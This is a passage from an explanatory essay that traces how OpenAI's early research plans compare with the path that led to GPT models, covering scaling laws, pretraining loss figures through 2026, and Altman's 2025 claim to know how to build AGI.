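Like Lenat, the people who founded OpenAI in 2015 wanted a machine that learns for itself, but they set no date and had only a rough idea of the method. That summer Altman invited a few of them to dinner in Menlo Park, California, where they talked mainly about what kind of organisation could make AI beneficial. They also discussed whether anyone could still build a first-rate laboratory from scratch and, according to Brockman's *My path to OpenAI*, concluded that it was "not obviously impossible".

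### Three steps from Napa

Greg Brockman then took the researchers he hoped to recruit on a trip to Napa, in California's wine country. According to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, a page introducing a podcast interview with him, the trip produced "the three-step technical plan OpenAI has followed for a decade". Summify's *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*, a machine-made summary of the interview, gives the steps:

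1. Solve reinforcement learning.
2. Solve unsupervised learning.
3. Gradually learn more complicated things.

Unsupervised learning means learning from unlabelled data. People had to label all of AlexNet's training photographs, but nobody could label everything a general system would have to learn.

Brockman evidently didn't make up the first two steps with hindsight, although he was speaking about ten years later and people often remember their plans as neater than they were. In a draft announcement from the time, YC Research, an offshoot of the start-up investor Y Combinator, which Altman then ran, promised to work towards breakthroughs "in unsupervised and reinforcement learning". The draft has no date, but its name for the laboratory, YC AI, also appears in an email that Altman sent in November 2015.

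### The four goals of June 2016

The technical goals that OpenAI (2016) published the following June were much more specific. Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Elon Musk, the entrepreneur who was then OpenAI's co-chairman, signed them:

1. Build a "living metric" of progress, which scores a single agent across many environments, including games, robotics and language tasks.
2. Get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework.
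3. Build an agent that can carry out a complex task described in words, and ask about anything ambiguous.
4. Train a single agent that can solve any game in the initial metric.

The four men wrote that "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal". They knew of promising methods for translating and answering questions, but of none for carrying on a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. They expected to need to invent new learning algorithms for these.

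Sutskever had been blunter in an email to Musk that February, which OpenAI (2024) published during a legal dispute with Musk. "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", he wrote. He thought large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than ideas. In 2016, then, the founders had a direction and some projects that they believed would lead to the missing ideas, but they were not claiming to know a path to AGI.

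### What became of the metric, the robot and the games

The metric depended on Gym, a collection of test environments that OpenAI had released that April. Researchers widely adopted Gym, and volunteers outside the company later took over its maintenance. In December 2016 OpenAI added Universe, which let agents use more than a thousand games and websites by viewing the screen's pixels and controlling a simulated keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never does anything useful on a web page, so it rarely earns a reward to learn from. OpenAI dropped Universe within about two years and never made a combined score across all these environments its main measure of progress.

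OpenAI returned to the idea behind Universe a decade later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman traces the idea to November 2015 and calls computer use perhaps the headline ability of GPT-6 Astra. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe, has since said that the project came far too early, because an agent first needs the kind of knowledge that a language model acquires in training. The founders' goal was sensible, but they could not have known that they needed to develop language models first.

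OpenAI never built the household robot. Bob McGrew, who later led its research, spent part of 2016 teaching a robot to play checkers. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* quotes him as calling this work "really far away from any form of commercialization". The team then turned to a robot hand. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that within six months the hand would master at least one of three tricks, such as solving a Rubik's Cube with one hand. It took 28 months to solve the cube, and it finished the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. A neural network trained in simulation moved the fingers, while conventional software worked out which faces to turn. In 2021 Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the robotics team, disclosed that OpenAI had disbanded it, and blamed a shortage of data. OpenAI began hiring roboticists again a few years later.

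Zaremba had explained on Y Combinator's podcast why OpenAI was interested in games. An infant on a volleyball court would fail, he said, but a child copes because of what it has learned from other games. OpenAI hoped that an agent trained on many games would apply what it had learned to new ones.

In practice its researchers put most of their effort into one game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Brockman recalled choosing it from a list of the most popular games. League of Legends topped the list but did not run on Linux. One engineer spent three months writing a bot by hand. A bot that learned by playing against itself, with no built-in assumptions about the game, beat the hand-written bot after a week or two of work. In August 2017 the learning bot defeated leading professionals in one-on-one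 matches.

For the full team game, OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 ordinary processor cores. Contrary Research reports that the system played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota a day. It beat the world champions in April 2019, though only 17 of the game's 100 or more characters were available. It could not play any other game, so it did not meet the goal of a single agent that could play many games.

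The Dota project is hard to classify as either engineering or research. Szymon Sidor, one of its researchers, told Y Combinator that the machine-learning science had taken perhaps a few person-weeks and that nearly all the rest was engineering. Brockman said in the same conversation that progress was unpredictable. In ordinary engineering he could have divided the system into components and counted how many were finished, but here the team had to try ideas. He later told the podcast Cheeky Pint that he had first set dates by which the bot would beat particular players. When the first date passed without a win, he began to schedule experiments instead. At the 2017 tournament, a professional won a game against the bot by using an item it had not encountered in training. By the OECD's criterion of uncertainty, the project was still research and development, even if most of the team spent their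 days writing infrastructure.

### What Sutskever expected in the summer of 2017

Dota also changed what OpenAI's leaders believed. Brockman said on Cheeky Pint that each time the team doubled the number of processor cores, performance about doubled too. He said that the benefit of scale was "what we observed", not something OpenAI had set out to prove. Researchers later described similar observations for language models with formulas called scaling laws. In July 2017 Sutskever still thought that several key ideas were missing, including how to make a system curious and able to cope with unfamiliar situations. But he now expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to run each big experiment in seven to ten days.

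Sutskever also favoured self-play, in which agents compete against each other. In an email of 12 June 2017 he called it "a key path to AGI". A child who plays chess against an adult may lose every game and learn little, but an agent that plays against a copy of itself always meets an opponent of its own strength. The opponent improves as the agent does, and this process has no obvious stopping point. Sutskever also noted that simple rules can lead to immensely complex strategies. His emails to Musk from that summer, which OpenAI published, include forecasts that can be checked.

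| Forecast, June or July 2017 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI will solve one-against-one Dota in a month | It took two months |
| OpenAI will completely solve adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) by the end of August | Nobody has solved them |
| Robotics will be "completely solved" within three years | Not by 2020, and not by 2026 |
| AI will prove a long-standing conjecture within three years | Not by 2020; AI proved several famous ones in 2026 |
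| AI will consistently win programming competitions within three years | Not by 2020; in 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university teams |
| There will be convincing chatbots within three years | About two years late, with ChatGPT in November 2022 |

The list is quite good as a guide to what AI would eventually do but much worse as evidence for self-play, since ChatGPT did not come from agents competing in a simulated world. ChatGPT depends on two papers posted the day Sutskever sent the June email, one by Google researchers on the transformer and one by a group from OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human preferences. In the email, Sutskever discussed Dota, robotics and self-play at length but did not mention either paper, unless he counted the second among the "smaller projects" at the end.

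### From Amazon reviews to GPT-3

The work that led to ChatGPT had begun that spring. Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever had trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They were surprised to find that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, even though nobody had labelled the reviews as positive or negative. With a little labelled data added afterwards, the network classified the sentiment of film reviews better than any earlier system.

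In hindsight the result makes sense, because tracking the tone of a text can help a network predict what comes next. If the earlier sentences were angry, "I bought this blender in May and it" is more likely to continue with "broke" than with "works". Brockman told Y Combinator that the effect disappeared in a slightly smaller network, and that nobody knew what a larger one would learn because no available computer could run it. In 2016 OpenAI had expected language to require new algorithms, but its first clear success came from training a bigger network on an old task, predicting the next symbol.

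The design of the network came from Google, where researchers wanted better machine translation. Earlier language networks read one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. To continue "The keys to the old cabinet" with "are", such a network has to keep the plural "keys" in its summary while it reads four more words. A transformer can look straight back. It scores how relevant each earlier word is and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the formula

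weight of word *i* = *e*^(score of word *i*) ÷ the sum of *e*^(score) over all the words.

If "keys" scores 2, "cabinet" 1 and "old" 0, and we ignore the other words, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The network mixes information from the three words in those proportions. During training it can do this for every position in a text at once, which suits graphics processors, whereas older networks had to process the text in order. Radford had been trying to build a language model for some time. Sutskever immediately saw the transformer's value for this work, according to Steven Levy's reporting in Wired, cited by The Algorithmic Bridge.

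Radford and his colleagues finished the first GPT, short for "generatively pretrained transformer", in June 2018. Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), which excerpts Levy's article, reports that they trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure. They then refined it for particular tasks with smaller sets of examples, such as questions from Quora. The model beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 language tests. Researchers outside OpenAI had already tried pretraining a network on plain text before teaching it a task.

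GPT did not immediately become OpenAI's main focus. A conference abstract for a talk by Brockman that September lists robot manipulation, Dota and language understanding as three signs that OpenAI's systems were becoming more general (O'Reilly, 2018).

GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, about 13 times as many as the first GPT, and learned from 8 million web pages. It would attempt a summary if someone added "TL;DR" to the end of an article, even though it hadn't been trained to summarise, but by one measure its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion adjustable numbers and could pick up many tasks from a few examples in the user's request. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while a version with 13 billion adjustable numbers got the sums right only about half the time. OpenAI's researchers had expected the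 larger model to predict text better, but they had not designed it to do arithmetic.

### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

GPT-3 continued text, so it might follow a question with a list of similar questions instead of an answer. The remedy came from the 2017 paper on human preferences, whose researchers wanted a safer way to tell an agent what people want. They had taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by showing a person about 900 pairs of short clips and asking which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip.

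The same method works on text. People compare two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. The probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B is taken to be

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(score of B − score of A)),

so a lead of 2 points means that they should choose A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

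OpenAI did not foresee how popular GPT would be. After GPT-3, its staff listed about a hundred possible products, could not settle on one, and decided to sell access to the model and let customers find uses. Brockman told Cheeky Pint that this "felt totally doomed", and he believes the first paying customer was a text adventure game. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had already finished training GPT-4 and mainly wanted practice at running such a service. Brockman told Stratechery that the public's enthusiasm was his "prediction error". About 200 people had tested ChatGPT before its release, and OpenAI had to pay them to use it.

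In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, as users of GPT-3 had noticed and Google researchers had shown systematically in 2022. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do this at length. o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. In a discussion published by OpenAI (2025), Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, said that no product planner would have proposed making a chatbot minutes slower. He credited many of the company's breakthroughs to people it had shielded from product deadlines for a year or two.

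### How many of the steps were planned

Whether these steps count as planned depends on which plan is meant. The table's second column describes how the work came about, and the third compares it with the Napa steps and the goals of 2016. Some labels are debatable, especially where OpenAI deliberately developed an idea from elsewhere.

| Step towards ChatGPT and its successors | How it came about | Place in the plans of 2015 and 2016 |
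|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron, 2017 | Found by accident | Only under the general heading of unsupervised learning |
| Transformer, 2017 | Taken from outside | None |
| GPT-1, 2018 | Planned, using Google's design | Only under unsupervised learning and the language goal |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 and 2020 | Planned, as larger versions of what had worked | None; Sutskever had ranked big clusters below ideas |
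| Training on human feedback, 2017 to 2022 | Planned with DeepMind, at first for safety | None |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Planned, using a finding from outside | Only under reinforcement learning |

Four of the six were planned when work on them began, one was an accident, and one came from outside. The early plans mentioned, at most, the name of a field or a goal for each. OpenAI's researchers could usually see the next step and were good at recognising which result to build on, but in 2016 they could not have listed all the steps in advance.

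### Followed for a decade, or too general to break

Brockman can fairly point out that OpenAI's models combine unsupervised learning, in the form of pretraining, with reinforcement learning, and that they have moved on to increasingly complicated tasks. The order changed, since pretraining succeeded first and reinforcement learning became central only later. OpenAI has not "solved" either in any final sense, but Summify's statement that the company "largely followed" the plan is reasonable.

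A sceptic would reply that the plan was so general that almost any progress would have fit it. Machine learning has three main branches, and by 2015 one of them, learning from labelled examples, already worked well. The first two Napa steps amount to working on the other two, and almost any success could count as the third step, gradually learning more complicated things. Yann LeCun held similar views. At the end of 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, learning from labelled examples as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He later rejected language models as a route to human-level AI. If someone could accept the same ingredients and still reject GPT, the Napa plan cannot have been what led OpenAI to it.

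The sceptic is mostly right, but the plan did rule out entering knowledge by hand, as Lenat had done with Cyc, and it committed OpenAI to problems harder than selling what already worked. If a descendant of Cyc had reached AGI first, the plan would have been wrong.

People inside OpenAI have also described a less orderly process. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said in the OpenAI discussion that when the company had about 140 employees, he asked McGrew, then vice-president of research, what was coming next so that he could prepare. McGrew smiled and said, "It's research." Kwon took this to mean that the company had to run on "a path of discovery and surprise". This is one colleague's memory of a brief exchange, but Altman's recollections agree with it. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he wrote that in the early days "it was difficult to figure out what specifically to work on", and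 that the team kept working out how to get past the next obstacle.

### A plan that admitted its gaps

The 2016 goals did better on the five tests than the Napa steps, because other people could check whether a robot did housework or an agent followed instructions. Nobody had yet shown a principle that worked for a general agent, and the founders said so. They listed the problems that remained, such as transferring knowledge from one task to another, but not how to solve them. The forecast for Dota was nearly right, but those for robotics were far too optimistic.

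OpenAI's early cost estimates were poor. OpenAI says that Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. In July 2017 Sutskever saw reason to believe that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough for AGI. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres within four years.

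## Scaling laws and what they can predict

Companies can commit such sums to data centres partly because they can predict one result of the spending quite precisely. Using small experiments, they can calculate a much larger model's loss before they train it. This is the strongest evidence that AI development has become engineering.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute a model's loss. Given the words "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the next token in the text is "chocolate" and the model gave it a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. At 40%, the loss would be 0.92. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over a long text.

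### The law of 2020 and its correction

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, on varying amounts of text. They found that if a team divides its compute well between a larger network and more text, then

loss = *k* ÷ compute^0.05,

where *k* is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by 29%. Halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. Some of the paper's trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the depth of the network hardly mattered. More compute therefore reliably helped, but each further gain cost far more than the last.

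The paper also gave a recipe for spending the compute. With ten times as much, a team should make the network about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Other laboratories followed similar proportions for two years. Then Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their formula has three parts:

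loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 411 ÷ *D*^0.28.

*N* is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and *D* is how many tokens it is trained on. No amount of training can bring the loss below 1.69, because some of what people write is unpredictable. DeepMind tested the new recipe by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as it had used for its earlier model, Gopher.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Training tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited text | Total, with the floor |
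|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher's developers had used too much of their compute on model size and too little on training text. Chinchilla did better on most tests, and scored 67.5% to Gopher's 60% on a broad exam of school and professional subjects. GPT-3 was also trained on too little text. By the rule of thumb drawn from Chinchilla, about 20 tokens per parameter, it needed nearly 12 times as much.

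Hoffmann's group blamed the error on how OpenAI had scheduled its training runs. Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) later traced it to other choices, such as ignoring the computation in the network's last layer. That layer accounts for a much larger share of the computation in a small network than in a large one, so the error grew as people extrapolated. The laboratories had trusted a precise formula well beyond the range in which anyone had tested it. They also found and fixed the error through ordinary engineering, by measuring the same quantity better.

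### What OpenAI foresaw about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. The team fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used it to predict the model's final loss on some of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The actual loss was close to the prediction. Large training runs then cost tens of millions of dollars, so it was valuable to know beforehand that one was likely to work.

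OpenAI also predicted one ability, how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast was good except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

Other abilities could not be predicted by extrapolation. One test describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether taking the bet was a sensible decision. Someone who accepts terrible odds and happens to win has still decided badly. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse because their answers depended on the outcome of the bet. Extending that trend would have led to a prediction that GPT-4 would fail, but it got almost every question right. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and said that it planned to register forecasts of abilities before future training runs.

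### From loss to abilities

Some apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring method, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, which counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, solves 0.8^10 of the sums, or 11%. At 90% per digit it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. A forecaster who tracks single digits could predict that rise, but has to know in advance which underlying measure will improve steadily, and nobody knows this for a task such as running a research project.

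Meta worked around part of the difficulty with its Llama 3 models in 2024. Its researchers used compute to predict a model's loss on the correct answers to a set of science questions, then used that loss to predict the percentage of questions it would answer correctly. The forecast for the largest model was only slightly too low. Such successes may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published results and found that only 39% of tasks closely followed a predictable trend. Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could completely alter the trend.

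Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula using only the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date of the finished one accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. He fitted it to the same 19 models, though, so the result does not show that the formula can predict a new model's score.

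Ivanov's second result is more relevant to claims about a path to AGI. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year. So roughly half of the progress (between 35% and 75%, given the uncertainty) came from something other than lower loss, mainly from training after pretraining. He was unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models, but OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 are one example. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

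Researchers have begun to measure how reinforcement learning scales, too. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes. Performance rose along an S-shaped curve, which levelled off at different heights for different recipes. They could predict the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. A team can therefore estimate the performance at which its current recipe will level off, but has to experiment to find a recipe that levels off higher.

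### How much came from scale

The scaling laws hold for a given training method. A new method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has the same effect as doubling the compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compares published models and attributes 60–95% of the improvement in recent years to more compute and the rest to better algorithms.

Even the smaller share represents a great deal of invention. A later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), puts the estimated saving in compute from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. The researchers removed innovations one at a time from small models and could explain less than a factor of ten. Adding gains reported by others still left the total below 100. They found most of the remainder when they repeated the comparison at several model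 sizes. The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute, so small experiments greatly understate its benefit to large models.

Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A design that uses only part of the network for each token might save 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A team that tested it only at the smaller scale could easily drop it. The effects of scale and algorithms are thus hard to separate, because the value of an idea depends on how much compute is available to use with it.

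The gains from scale depended heavily on the transformer, which OpenAI had neither planned nor invented. This weakens the claim that scaling alone was the path to AGI. For the same reason, small training runs can forecast the loss of a larger model built the same way but may mislead a team choosing between designs.

### OpenAI's loss record

Outsiders knew little about how the leading companies' losses had changed until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of data. If so, the loss measures what matters most. OpenAI measured it on code from its own projects that the models had not trained on.

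overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises most of the figures below. The one for the unreleased model comes from a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
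|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| An unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small differences in this number evidently accompany large differences in what models can do. But few people could have guessed that models would start to settle famous conjectures at 0.76. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify the abilities either, since "transformative" could describe almost any impressive result.

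*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models and put the break between them in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. In the earlier period, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

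Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. If a company quadruples its compute every year, the 2020 law predicts that its loss will fall by 6.7% a year. Starting from GPT-4's 0.91, the loss would fall by 0.061 in the first year, 0.057 in the second and 0.053 in the third. OpenAI's loss fell much more slowly than this until early 2026 and much faster after that.

Over the whole period the two deviations nearly cancel out. Such steady growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have brought the loss to about 0.71 by November 2026, and OpenAI's best model was at 0.732. The agreement is partly luck, because the exponent of 0.05 comes from general text, the calculation ignores any floor on the loss, and OpenAI has not disclosed its compute. It still makes a simple explanation credible. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had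 failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute all at once. gw treats this as the default explanation, without claiming to know that it is true.

The measurements may also exaggerate the break. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new method produces 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01, which could hide progress in the flat years unless OpenAI corrected for it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because newer models train on more code. Ivanov found that code, web pages and mixed text gave much the same results for his 19 models, which makes Ord's concern about code less serious.

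A more basic puzzle is that capabilities did not improve on the same timetable as pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly moving. It links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In 2026, the loss broke its trend while capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as written-out reasoning, a difference the loss does not capture.

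### What a beaten forecast is worth

Under NASA's rule for leaving a technology readiness level, a result fails if it is far better than predicted, just as it does if it is too poor. AI progress that far exceeds the forecast may look like support for the claim that AI is now engineering, but it does not meet this test.

What the surprise shows about scaling laws depends on its cause. If OpenAI finally got its large training runs to work, the loss fell because effective compute rose, as the scaling law predicts, and the flat years were a failure of execution. If researchers instead found much better ways to train, a scaling law for the old recipe could not have predicted the improvement, and the acceleration would be evidence that the pace of progress still depends on research. Pachocki expects more acceleration because he thinks AI could help bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in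 pretraining as soon as 2027.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it can't show which explanation is right. Raschka would like to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis. Forecasts that OpenAI made before each run would be even more useful. If its staff forecast 0.76 before getting that result, rather than 0.82, they understood their system, even if everyone else was surprised. gw's account and the rough calculation above both support the first explanation for much of the break, but better methods probably contributed too.

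### A continuing trend and a path to AGI

Whether the loss will keep falling does not settle whether scaling leads to AGI, though people often treat it as if it did. The trend could stop for several reasons. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032 if they stayed on course. Each further cut in the loss takes a larger multiple of compute. The loss also has a floor, at an unknown level, because even a perfect predictor could not tell whether a programmer will name a variable "total" or "sum". OpenAI's figures for 2026 show that none of these obstacles had stopped pretraining by then, though many had expected in 2024 and 2025 that they would. Regular trends in other technologies have lasted for decades.

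Loss could keep falling on trend for years without leading to AGI, because nobody has established what loss AGI requires, or whether any loss is enough. Lenat's plan for Cyc had the same gap. But Cyc never gained the promised ability, whereas lower loss has repeatedly brought new abilities, including some that sceptics had ruled out.

If prediction is the source of intelligence, as Pachocki holds, there is reason to expect this to continue. To predict the last line of a difficult proof, a model has to do some of the mathematics. The argument is weaker for abilities that leave little trace in text or that involve changing over time. A model with a loss of 0.70 predicts better than one with a loss of 0.91, but it is no closer to the continual learning that Sutskever considered essential.

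Lower loss is not strictly necessary either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to words that occur there. They also think it plausible that post-training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and later co-founded Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

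In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the regularity of scaling laws among the informative inputs to AGI forecasts. They also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. Such forecasters can use scaling laws to narrow their estimates of next year's loss and still disagree about the rest, including when AGI will arrive.

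### Scaling by the five tests

As a plan for reducing loss, scaling passes all five tests, with some reservations. Anyone with the model and the text can check whether the goal has been met, and the principle has worked from tiny networks to the largest ones. The remaining obstacles are mostly chips, electricity, data and the difficulties of very large training runs. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with 10,000 times less compute, and a team that keeps its training recipe can estimate the compute for its next model well enough to base a decision on it. The error that Chinchilla corrected and OpenAI's flat years are setbacks of a kind common in large engineering projects.

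Scaling passes fewer tests as a path to AGI than as a way to lower loss. We can check whether AGI has been reached only as well as we can define it, and no formula relates AGI to a model's loss. Scaling has produced one ability after another, which is more than Simon, Rosenblatt or Lenat could show, but it has not produced models that learn from experience while in use. Nobody can fully list what remains to be done without knowing which abilities lower loss will fail to bring. Forecasts of particular abilities have a mixed record, and estimating the cost of AGI would require the missing formula.

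## OpenAI's claim in January 2025 that it knew how to build AGI

In January 2025 OpenAI had evidence of progress beyond falling loss. A few months earlier it had shown that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason at length, and Altman began his post *Reflections* by announcing that the company had moved on to "the next paradigm". Later in the post he claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, which is probably the decade's best-known claim to know a path to AGI. Before we can score it as a prediction, we have to settle what he predicted.

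### What Altman predicted

Altman gave no date for AGI in the post, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 5 January. In a Bloomberg interview from about the same time, quoted by TIME, he said AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He also called AGI "a very sloppy term". OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of paid work, but VentureBeat cites another definition the company has used, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

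Altman also hedged his claim, writing that there was "still so much we don't know" and that OpenAI now had to build things it had not understood a few years earlier. Two weeks later, when rumours spread that the company had secretly reached AGI, he wrote on X that it had not and told his followers to cut their expectations by a factor of 100 (Fortune, 2025).

The claim most naturally means that OpenAI would build the system its charter describes by developing the methods it had in January 2025, without another basic discovery. This prediction would be wrong if OpenAI never built such a system, or if it succeeded only after somebody discovered a new principle. Altman set no deadline in the post, so nobody can yet say that OpenAI has failed to build the system, but the events of 2025 and 2026 are evidence about both possibilities.

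### Why reasoning models made the claim credible

Fast Company Middle East took Altman's "next paradigm" to mean o1 and its successor o3, which use more compute while they answer a question. Bob McGrew, who led OpenAI's research until 2024, explained to Sequoia Capital why this matters. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers, but only if they have time and something to write on. GPT-3 had to answer straight away. It could not easily learn to work through a problem first from existing text, because people publish their conclusions and leave out most of their thinking. Reinforcement learning let later models find useful ways of thinking for themselves.

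Progress was fast. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, three months after releasing o1. It reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which earlier models had solved 2%. Epoch AI, which runs the test, later found that the version OpenAI released solved only about 10%, which was still a large improvement.

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can grade the result, as it can for a sum or a program. Simon's executive, who had to draft a sick-leave policy, had no such grader. Whether the new method led to AGI therefore depended largely on whether skills learned on gradable problems would carry over to other work. McGrew thought they would, and said that training a model on mathematics also makes it better at legal reasoning. If this holds widely, a laboratory can train a model on problems that are easy to grade, and the model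 will gain many other skills without separate training. If it doesn't, somebody has to devise training problems and a way of grading them for each kind of job, which would take much longer and be less certain to work.

### McGrew's stronger version

Sequoia Capital published its 2025 interview with McGrew under the title *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. The three he named were language models built on transformers, scaled pretraining, and reasoning. He also expected models to handle more kinds of input, such as images. He thought that people looking back from 2035 would find that nothing "new and fundamental" had been added.

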